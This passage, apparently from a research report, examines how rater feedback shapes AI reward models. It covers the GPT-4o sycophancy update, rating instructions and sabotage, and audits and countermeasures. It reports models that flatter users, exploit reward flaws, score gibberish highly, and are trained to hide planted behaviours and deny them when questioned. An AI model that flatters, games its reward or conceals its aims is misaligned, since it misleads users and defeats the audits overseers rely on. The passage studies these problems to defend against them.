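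Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI published no figures showing this effect, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that under the old mixture of signals, flattering replies scored 0.16 below candid ones on average, and that each of three changes raised the score of flattering replies by 0.07. After any one change, flattering replies would still score 0.09 lower, and after any two, 0.02 lower, so training would still favour candour. After all three, they would score 0.05 higher, and training would favour flattery.

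The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers found its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No specific result published |
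| A/B test with a small group of users | Votes, side-by-side choices and how much people used it | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers weren't specifically checking for it either, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

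The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on users' votes. If people give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, training on their votes makes the model more agreeable, and the next group of users approves of the result. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small group of real users could easily approve of a more agreeable model in this way. The staff testers were the only check that didn't depend on the votes or on a fixed set of questions.

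### What the case proves about votes

The company, which has the best access to the evidence, believes user votes probably helped make its product more sycophantic. This case is more direct evidence than the experiments with simulated users' votes, because the voters were real and the product had about 500 million weekly users. It also shows that a large developer with several layers of testing can miss the problem.

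OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the vote signal and compare the two versions. It didn't publish such a comparison, the votes, or the weights on the signals. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

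OpenAI's two accounts also differ on whether using thumbs-up votes was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described training on the votes as normal practice and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published later the same week, described the votes as an additional signal that came with the update. OpenAI may have already used votes in some form and given them a larger role in April, but neither post makes this clear. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, called OpenAI's earlier explanation "paper thin".

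The case also concerns agreement more than accuracy. OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and published no count of false statements. A model that urges someone to act on an impulse may do serious harm without stating anything false.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, an early trial for volunteers, and feedback methods that favour long-term satisfaction. Those feedback methods still rely on satisfaction, and someone who believes a false claim about a cold supplement may be pleased with the answer for years because most colds go away anyway.

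Restoring the old version removed the added sycophancy, but the old version may also have been quite sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that three open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before any preference training. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune that the problem needed more than a quick fix.

### What OpenAI asks its raters to reward

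By 2026 OpenAI was using paid raters to discourage flattery. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 404 Media, 2026) describes leaked instruction guides, internal messages and the rating system for a project that employs hundreds of contractors. Each contractor reads a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarises what the user wanted, then rates and criticises several replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the investigation.

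The guides tell raters to discourage sycophancy, overuse of emojis and stock AI phrases, and replies in which ChatGPT claims human experience. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, for example, but not that it cooks as a chef. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame GPT-4o's sycophancy in part for users' suicides, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to change its raters' priorities.

An instruction to mark down flattery can correct a bias that raters might otherwise add. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, who had no such instruction, tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. A rater given this instruction may choose the more candid reply even while liking the other one better.

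The reports differ on how much accuracy counts. One guide that Cox quotes calls for "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is clear, natural and suitably warm. But according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily's raters don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and other teams probably assess it. Both can be true if guides call for accuracy but raters have little time or duty to check it.

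The difference matters because many harmful errors aren't obvious. If the false reply about the cold supplement invents a convincing trial, a rater who flags only obvious errors may give it full marks for accuracy, and the rating will then depend on how warm and clear the writing is. An instruction against flattery wouldn't help if the invented trial appears in a calm, professional reply.

If OpenAI combines the Project Lily ratings with a separate check by experts, that check could correct the ratings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it combines them, or whether the ratings train a reward model or only measure progress. A reviewer also said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, so ratings from different months may reflect different standards.

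The raters sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT, including where the user may live. This could help them notice that a cheerful answer is dangerous for a particular user, but it could also help them work out what that user would like to hear.

### Raters who use AI to do the rating

Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of OpenAI's contractors had been handing their work to AI. Three contractors on OpenAI projects said the rules forbade this, and two of them said people had been fired for it. One described the firings as constant. Another admitted using AI as "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that questioned the authenticity of their work.

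Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Nobody outside the projects knows what share of the contractors use AI, because the dismissals include only those whom reviewers caught. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts ban AI use and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken the ban.

Ratings copied from an AI are a problem even if the AI is as accurate as the raters. If five raters all paste in one AI model's answer, their majority vote is no more reliable than that single answer, because the votes aren't independent. Their agreement would also look like a sign of quality. If the AI favours confident or agreeable prose, that bias enters the training data as the opinion of five people.

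The people who check raters for cheating are not allowed to use AI detection software, which one guide calls unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They also mustn't tell a rater what made them suspicious, so that cheaters don't learn to hide those signs. This secrecy probably catches more cheaters, but it also makes it harder for honest raters who work fast to contest an accusation.

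Another source, who had worked for various AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by sometimes choosing replies at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. The rater doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. The earlier arithmetic on reversed labels mostly supports that doubt. Raters who always reverse their honest choice narrow the accurate reply's lead, but they would have to make up half the workforce to erase it.

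This rater wanted to spoil the training in general. A rater who always voted for one false claim, as in the earlier poisoning examples, would need far fewer others voting the same way.

### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Other raters say they want to do the job well but lack the time or knowledge. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies Google with raters. Thousands of these workers rate and moderate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI summaries of search results. Casilli (2025) reposted parts of the report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

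One rater told the Guardian that the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate a reply of about 500 words. Reading the reply takes roughly two minutes, so if it makes ten factual claims, she has a little over a minute to check each one and no time to write up the rating. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes per reading question and approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

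Some raters also worked on subjects they didn't understand. One with no medical training described having to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer and worrying about the patients who might read them. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* had already reported a related change in December 2024. GlobalLogic's raters had been allowed to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths, but new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know.

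Google defended the change by saying that raters also judge style and format, which need no expertise, and that accuracy shouldn't be affected because raters score only what they understand. This defence holds if the rating form separates judgements of style and format from those that need expertise, and if whoever uses the ratings takes account of the raters' notes. If the form produces a single overall score, a fluent answer about chemotherapy gets credit for its fluency, and whether the accurate answer wins depends on raters who are close to guessing. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a biased minority of 9% can then be enough to decide the result.

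The Guardian reported that when two raters disagreed, some teams held meetings to reach a consensus. Workers said the more forceful rater sometimes bullied the other into changing an answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies such work, warned in the article that people with more status or motivation can sway the group. These meetings raise the measured rate of agreement and remove the record of disagreement. A reward model trained on the final ratings would treat the question as more certain than the raters did.

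Not all raters are rushed novices. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. Nieman Lab interviewed journalists, some with over a decade of experience, who took work through Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI. Their tasks included grading the accuracy of outputs, which is close to their usual job. The interviews with ten of the thousands of workers also overrepresent people with complaints and can't show how common their experiences are. But they do show that some raters received tasks they weren't qualified to judge, and Google didn't deny giving that instruction.

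Google also told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure how well its systems work. If so, these ratings may not train a reward model, but they could still shape the product. For example, if Google releases whichever of several versions raters like best, it is applying best-of-N selection to whole systems.

### Aims set by companies and governments

Raters can make mistakes when they are short of time, and they also pass on someone else's aims when they follow instructions. Companies publish only part of those instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more open than most such documents. Its goals include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that its goals can conflict and that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. A rater applying the goal of protecting the company might reasonably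 prefer a vague answer about a lawsuit against OpenAI to a precise one, although no published rating guide contains that instruction.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a more openly political aim. In February 2025 Business Insider reported, from internal documents and interviews with workers, that the company told the people training its chatbot Grok to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They were also to avoid subjects such as racism and Islamophobia unless a user raised them. Some of the workers thought that the project favoured right-wing opinions. Musk has long argued the opposite case, that rival companies train their systems to be politically correct and that Grok should correct for this.

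Both descriptions could fit the same instruction. Suppose 70% of a rating team leans left and prefers a left-leaning answer to a disputed political question, while 30% prefer a right-leaning one. Without instructions, the left-leaning answer gets a score lead of 0.85. An instruction to prefer an answer that presents both positions fairly would remove that lead. An instruction to prefer the right-leaning answer, obeyed by 90% of the team, would give that answer a lead of 2.2. Raters' own opinions partly cancel out, but an instruction to favor one side pushes them all the same way, so it can create a larger bias than the one it was meant to correct.

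Chinese law requires AI developers to pass the state's content standards on to raters. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that could subvert state power or harm national unity. The measures also cover labelling, which includes rating. Developers must write clear labelling rules that meet the measures' requirements, train their labellers to obey the law, and check samples of the work.

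The Chinese government argues that a service that reaches millions of people should follow the same standards as other media. The measures also require steps to prevent discrimination and make output more accurate and reliable. The objection is that accuracy and political acceptability can conflict. A rater can follow the law and reward an accurate answer about vaccines, but on a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the same rater has to prefer a refusal to an accurate account.

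In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful on factual questions, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Supporters can point to the order's own example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures because an instruction to show diverse people had overridden accuracy.

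Critics object that the order isn't neutral, since the only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. They also say a supplier afraid of losing a contract may avoid accurate statements about race or sex. Suppliers can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order doesn't name rating guides, though they could count as relevant documents. A supplier could therefore disclose a neutral system prompt for a model whose raters had followed partisan instructions.

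### Telling ratings apart from other causes

A politically slanted answer doesn't show that raters had slanted instructions. The text used to train the model before any rating may lean one way, the system prompt may contain instructions on what to say, or a separate filter may block or replace the answer. Outsiders often see only the final text, which makes these causes hard to tell apart.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and many people blamed xAI's effort to make it less "woke". xAI blamed a change to the software that fed instructions to the Grok account, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If xAI is right, the leaked training documents don't explain those posts, but outsiders can't confirm its account without seeing the model and the instructions as they were that week. OpenAI's emergency change in April 2025 also suggests that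 new instructions can change a system's behavior without changing the model. The company says a new system prompt removed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours, before it replaced the model.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a model's censorship comes from training or from a separate filter. When Wired tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the company's app began answering some sensitive questions and then deleted the text, which points to a filter outside the model. DeepSeek had also released the model's weights, so Wired could run a copy without the app. Some of the censorship disappeared, but the model's answers still followed the government's line. Training caused this remaining bias, though the test can't show whether it came from the ratings or from the text the model learned from earlier.

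| Developer | What is known about its rating instructions | What people have inferred from answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extracts from leaked guides that discourage flattery, and the published Model Spec | How far the instructions changed ChatGPT |
| Google | Guidance to GlobalLogic on skipping prompts, and workers' accounts | Whether rushed ratings cause errors in Gemini |
| xAI | Documents that workers shared with Business Insider | Whether the instructions gave Grok its political slant |
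| DeepSeek | The national rules on labelling, but not its own guides | Whether its refusals come from ratings |

Even a complete rating guide would not show how the ratings affected the model, because raters misread instructions, ignore them, or give the job to an AI. Measuring that effect requires giving the same questions and system prompt to copies of the model from before and after it was trained on the ratings. Yang and colleagues could do this for sycophancy in open models, but only OpenAI could do it for the GPT-4o update.

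## Tests of audits and countermeasures

To find or correct bad preferences before releasing a system, a developer can check the raters, help them judge, delay rating until an answer's consequences are clear, correct the reward model, hand the rating to an AI system, or search the trained model for faults. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, mostly on open models. Nearly all the remedies assume that the developer wants accurate answers.

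### Checking raters with known answers

Developers mix gold items, which are test comparisons with known right answers, into a rater's ordinary work. Suppose an honest rater gets 20% of gold items wrong. On 25 items, that rater makes 5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2. Fifteen errors is five standard deviations above the average, and about one honest rater in 75,000 would make at least that many by chance.

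Few cases are that clear, so the developer needs a cutoff. Removing raters with ten or more errors would catch 89% of those who guess on every item, but also 1.7% of the honest ones, or about 170 people in a workforce of 10,000.

A rater who sells cold supplements and lies only about them is much harder to find. If supplements make up 2% of the work, about four of 200 gold items will cover them. An honest rater makes 40 errors in 200, give or take 6. The seller gets all four supplement items wrong, where an honest rater would miss about one, so the seller's expected total is 43, which is within the honest rater's usual range.

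Sorting the errors by topic helps a little. An honest rater gets all four items on a given topic wrong only once in 625 times, but a developer who checks 50 topics will find at least one such failure in about 8% of honest raters. Picking a suspicious topic in advance and writing many items about it works better. With 20 supplement items, an honest rater makes about four errors and the seller makes 20. But the developer then has to guess which topics raters might want to lie about, and the seller may notice that supplements keep coming up.

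Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested how well gold items pick out good raters. They paid 90 people online to choose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The gold items looked like the other pairs for 45 people and contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" for the other 45.

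| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types of item separated better raters from worse ones, the disguised items more sharply. But accuracy was measured as agreement with the data set's earlier labels, on pairs where a reward model was already confident in those labels. Another reward model had selected the gold items by its own confidence. If reward models and earlier raters both tend to favour confident falsehoods, gold items chosen this way will penalise raters who notice the errors. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would reduce this risk.

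Liu and colleagues also worked out how raters respond to a pass mark. A rater who expects a test can save effort by doing just well enough to pass. If effort were fixed, the variance from luck in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the developer added gold items. When raters adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by about 58%. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. A hundred would take up 11% of the working time of a rater with OpenAI's InstructGPT workload of about 825 prompts. Liu and colleagues' theory gives each rater one level of effort for all items, so it doesn't cover a rater who is careful about everything except supplements.

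Attention checks and agreement checks catch different faults. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of how people label hate speech in German TikTok comments, included between 3 and 10 attention checks per 100 items. The researchers excluded one person who failed these checks and another who passed them but agreed too little with the other raters on whether comments were negative (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a rule against low agreement would also exclude a lone expert among uninformed raters.

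### Helping raters find the error

AI systems can help honest raters catch errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. When the code contained naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

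The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject sound code. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The critics were also trained with RLHF, so a plausible report of a non-existent bug may have earned good ratings for the same reasons that a plausible answer does.

AI assistance can also make raters less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI system. When they saw the system's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. When they saw only search results, or a debate between two sides, they did no better or worse than without help. The researchers suspect that raters may have ignored this material.

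An AI assistant's mistakes can matter more for training than raters' average accuracy suggests. Suppose an assistant is right about 85% of questions, and its help raises the share of raters who choose the accurate reply on those questions from 70% to 90%. On the other 15%, its wrong verdict lowers the share from 55% to 35%. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 82%, but on the questions the assistant gets wrong, the score difference in log-odds moves from 0.20 in favour of the accurate reply to 0.62 in favour of the false one. Training would then teach the system the assistant's mistakes, and most raters who used the assistant would confirm them.

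Independent experts with time to check sources avoid this problem but cost more. At Project Lily's reported rate of $50 an hour, having one rater spend half an hour on each of the 33,000 prompts in OpenAI's InstructGPT ranking data would cost about $825,000. Panels of three to five, which Wen and colleagues needed to settle their reading questions, would cost between $2.5 million and $4.1 million. A large company could afford that, but it might have more trouble finding enough people who know about chemotherapy, tax law and the other subjects users ask about.

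### Rating after the consequences

People often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which uses a model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result, and collects the rating only then.

The main test of hindsight RLHF used a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the chatbot can see the products' features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, rated the conversations and simulated the outcomes. In ordinary RLHF, it rated each conversation as soon as the customer had decided. In the hindsight version, it gave its rating after the simulation showed whether the product met the customer's need. Each version used 10,000 training comparisons.

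With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' choices fell below zero, meaning that buying nothing would have served them better. With hindsight ratings, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, half with each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

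| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. An A/B test that relied on immediate satisfaction, like one of OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update, would have given no reason to prefer the honest one. The honesty also carried over to other subjects, although the training covered only shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the model trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

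The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A false promise about a television's features can raise a customer's hopes without changing what the television does. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even when the simulator has mistaken beliefs, because the chatbot still gains nothing by misleading the rater.

An AI system trained with a mistaken simulator would still learn the simulator's mistakes. In the shopping study, product data showed whether a purchase was good. For the cold supplement, the simulator would need the trial results, which the raters lacked. Waiting for real outcomes wouldn't help much either, since most colds clear up anyway. Participants in the shopping study who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so their later ratings couldn't penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a product they needed. The researchers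 also tested a version in simulation in which the rater had all the information about the outcome.

### Correcting the reward model

A developer can also test what the reward model has learned from the ratings. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the best available. They took multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the right answer its highest score, added a message in which the user suggested an answer, and counted how often the model preferred the user's answer.

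| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Sided with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the results in the left-hand column, because each model had scored the right answer highest before the user spoke. The newer models range from 24% to 58%, so the choice of reward model matters a great deal. Anyone can run this test before training begins.

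The researchers also tried to remove biases from the finished reward models. They averaged a model's internal activity over answers with some trait, such as opening with "I'm not entirely sure", and over the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's internal space. They then removed the part of the activity along that direction before the model computed its score.

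The correction reduced two faults in how the models scored hedged answers. Before the correction, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed doubt, and all of them scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. The correction needed little labelled data and no retraining, and accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% with all the corrections combined). But corrections could backfire at the wrong strength. One doubled the link between stated confidence and correctness in one model and cut it by more than half in another.

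Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing some other problem. They conclude that the reward model's signal for agreeing with the user overlaps with useful signals. That is plausible, since most users who state a fact are presumably right.

Earlier attempts to correct a bias had produced the opposite one. Developers of the newer reward models had curated their data to stop the models favouring long answers, but some of those models then scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

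Papadatos and Freedman had reported more success at reducing agreement two years earlier. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), they trained a small classifier to score agreement from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, except that it applies whether or not the user is wrong. They had a language model comment on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and kept the comment with the highest reward out of up to 32. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the corrected one.

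The two results don't really conflict. A poem has no right answer, so the test couldn't detect whether the penalty also lowered the reward for justified agreement, which is where Fein and colleagues' correction failed. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't train a model against the corrected reward, so their test doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. They note that such classifiers can be brittle and that the method needs access to the reward model, which the makers of many leading systems don't release.

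Reward models can also make errors that no rater would. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that scores well. Their main target was the Skywork Llama model, which ranked first on the benchmark Fein and colleagues used. In two set-ups, 97.6% and 100% of the texts scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, against 17.5 for GPT-5. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even the smaller gap corresponds to predicted odds of about ten million to one that a rater would choose the gibberish.

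Random text scored badly, so a model would find high-scoring gibberish only under strong optimisation. Ordinary RLHF also penalises drift from the original model, which should keep gibberish out of most products. The finding matters more for interpreting benchmarks. A high rank shows that a reward model orders ordinary answers well, but training pushes a system towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any in the benchmark.

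### AI judges and written principles

A developer can replace the raters instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and compares answers according to a list of written principles, and its choices train the reward model. According to Liang and colleagues, other researchers have found that AI feedback works about as well as human ratings for training. An AI judge doesn't tire or need bonus pay, and it can compare millions of answers. Paid raters with a product to sell, such as a supplement, can't corrupt its choices.

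Someone who can talk to the judge might be able to sway its verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared two ways of showing leading models a disagreement. Either the model saw both answers at once and judged between them, or it gave an answer and a user then objected. The models were more likely to endorse the objection when it came as a user's follow-up. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give way even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did. Most of Wu's judges likewise changed their choice when someone argued for the other reply.

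A developer can use this result by showing the judge both answers together, with no conversation in which anyone can object. AI judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so it helps to show each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts where the same answer wins both times. Neither step gives the judge knowledge it lacks, so a judge that believes the supplement works will prefer the false reply in either order.

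Written principles can also reflect their author's aims. Suppose the supplement's seller runs the company and writes, "Prefer the answer that keeps customers confident in our products." Some human raters would misunderstand, forget or quietly ignore that instruction. If 90% obeyed it, the false reply would have a score lead of 2.2. If an AI judge obeyed it 99% of the time, the lead would be 4.6. Using an AI judge removes the weak safeguard of human reluctance.

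Written principles can be easier to audit than instructions to a large workforce. A list of principles is short. If the judge model's weights are also public, an outsider can rerun the judge on new pairs of answers to see how it applies the principles, which isn't possible with ten thousand contractors whose guidelines keep changing.

### Searching a trained model for hidden behaviour

Even after earlier checks, a finished model may have a habit that its developer doesn't know about or doesn't mention. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find one. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and then to conceal that aim, and asked teams who didn't know what was wrong to investigate it. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

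Such an exercise works only once with the same people, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a repeatable version in which an AI agent investigated 56 models. Each model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, promoting itself, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

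| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat normally and set the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also write the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for the tool. When the agent had to write its own inputs, these tools helped no more than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the three in the table, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

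One example shows why the unusual forms of access help. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work there. An agent that could have the model write the user's side of a conversation saw it invent users who said they were Anthropic researchers. That agent followed up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

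A customer of a chat product has about the level of access in the first row, or less, since many products don't let users set the system prompt. Customers usually can't make the model continue raw text or write a user's messages, and they can't read its internal activity or search its training data. Some habits still show up in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably identified flattery by chatting. It identified deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts by chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from an automated tool that runs many test conversations. So a customer has a fair chance of noticing flattery, but is less likely to notice that a system agrees with mistakes.

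These success rates are probably higher than real audits would achieve, because the agent knew that each model had one planted behaviour, and a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The better tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Learning from example conversations is closer to how ratings shape a system, and on models that had learned that way and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues saw this difference when a probe that had caught a planted fault did little better than guessing on a model trained with PPO.

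### Which causes the remedies reach

An evaluator can rate a false reply highly by mistake, out of personal taste, because of instructions, or with hostile intent. A remedy that works for one of these causes often does nothing for another.

| Remedy | Error | Taste | Instructed aim | Hostile aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Finds careless raters, if the official answers are right | Only where a gold item pits taste against accuracy | No, since the developer writes the answers | Only if the items cover the liar's topic |
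| Critiques and source checks | Yes, except where the assistant is wrong | Slightly | No | No |
| Hindsight ratings | Yes, where the outcome reveals the truth | Yes, where pleasant advice turns out badly | Only if the aim depends on deceiving the customer | No |
| Correcting the reward model | Hardly | Hedging and length, but not yet agreement | No | No |
| AI judges | Where the judge knows more than raters | Replaces the raters' taste with the judge's | No, and it may enforce the aim more strictly | Removes dishonest paid raters, but not people who can argue with the judge |
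| Searching the trained model | Finds some behaviours, whatever caused them | Same | Same, if someone other than the developer does it | Same |

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose median voting rules, which would give some protection against raters who exaggerate but none against a false belief that most raters share. Wei and colleagues tried penalties on their courtroom prosecutors, but these penalties help only if the developer chooses to apply them.

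The instructed-aim column is the emptiest because the developer controls nearly all of these remedies. It writes the gold answers and the principles, chooses the simulator, and decides which biases to remove from the reward model. A developer who wants customers to believe a supplement works could use each remedy to make the false reply win more reliably. For example, gold items would flag raters who kept choosing the accurate answer.

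Outsiders would need to see the rating instructions to catch a company telling raters to favour sales or a political side. So far they have mostly learned about rating instructions through leaks and workers' accounts, as with OpenAI's Project Lily and xAI's training of Grok. A rule that companies must publish their guides would expose such instructions and might deter companies from writing them. The case for this rule rests more on argument than on experiment. Companies can fairly object that a full guide would help cheats, but they could publish what raters should reward and withhold the signs that reviewers use to spot cheating.

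Publishing the instructions given to raters would still leave gaps. A manager can tell raters what to prefer without writing it down. A neutral guide also doesn't show how much weight the ratings carry. OpenAI attributed the problems with its GPT-4o update to the mixture of reward signals, which no rating guide would have revealed. Fein and colleagues similarly argue that reward models' biases follow from developers' decisions and may go unnoticed until someone measures them carefully.

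An outside auditor with access to the reward model could measure whether it favours the developer. Suppose the auditor writes 200 pairs of replies about the developer's products, each pairing an accurate criticism with a false reassurance, and 200 matching pairs about competitors' products. If the reward model scores the false reassurance higher in 45% of the first set and 30% of the second, the difference of 15 points is about three times its standard error of 4.8 points. That would be good evidence that the reward favours the developer, whether because of an instruction, the raters' loyalty or an accident of the data. Rating guides and samples of the ratings would help identify the cause, and copies of the AI model from before and after training would show how much of the preference had reached users. The auditor would also need proof that this reward model was the one used in training,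 because a developer hiding a bias could hand over a less biased one.
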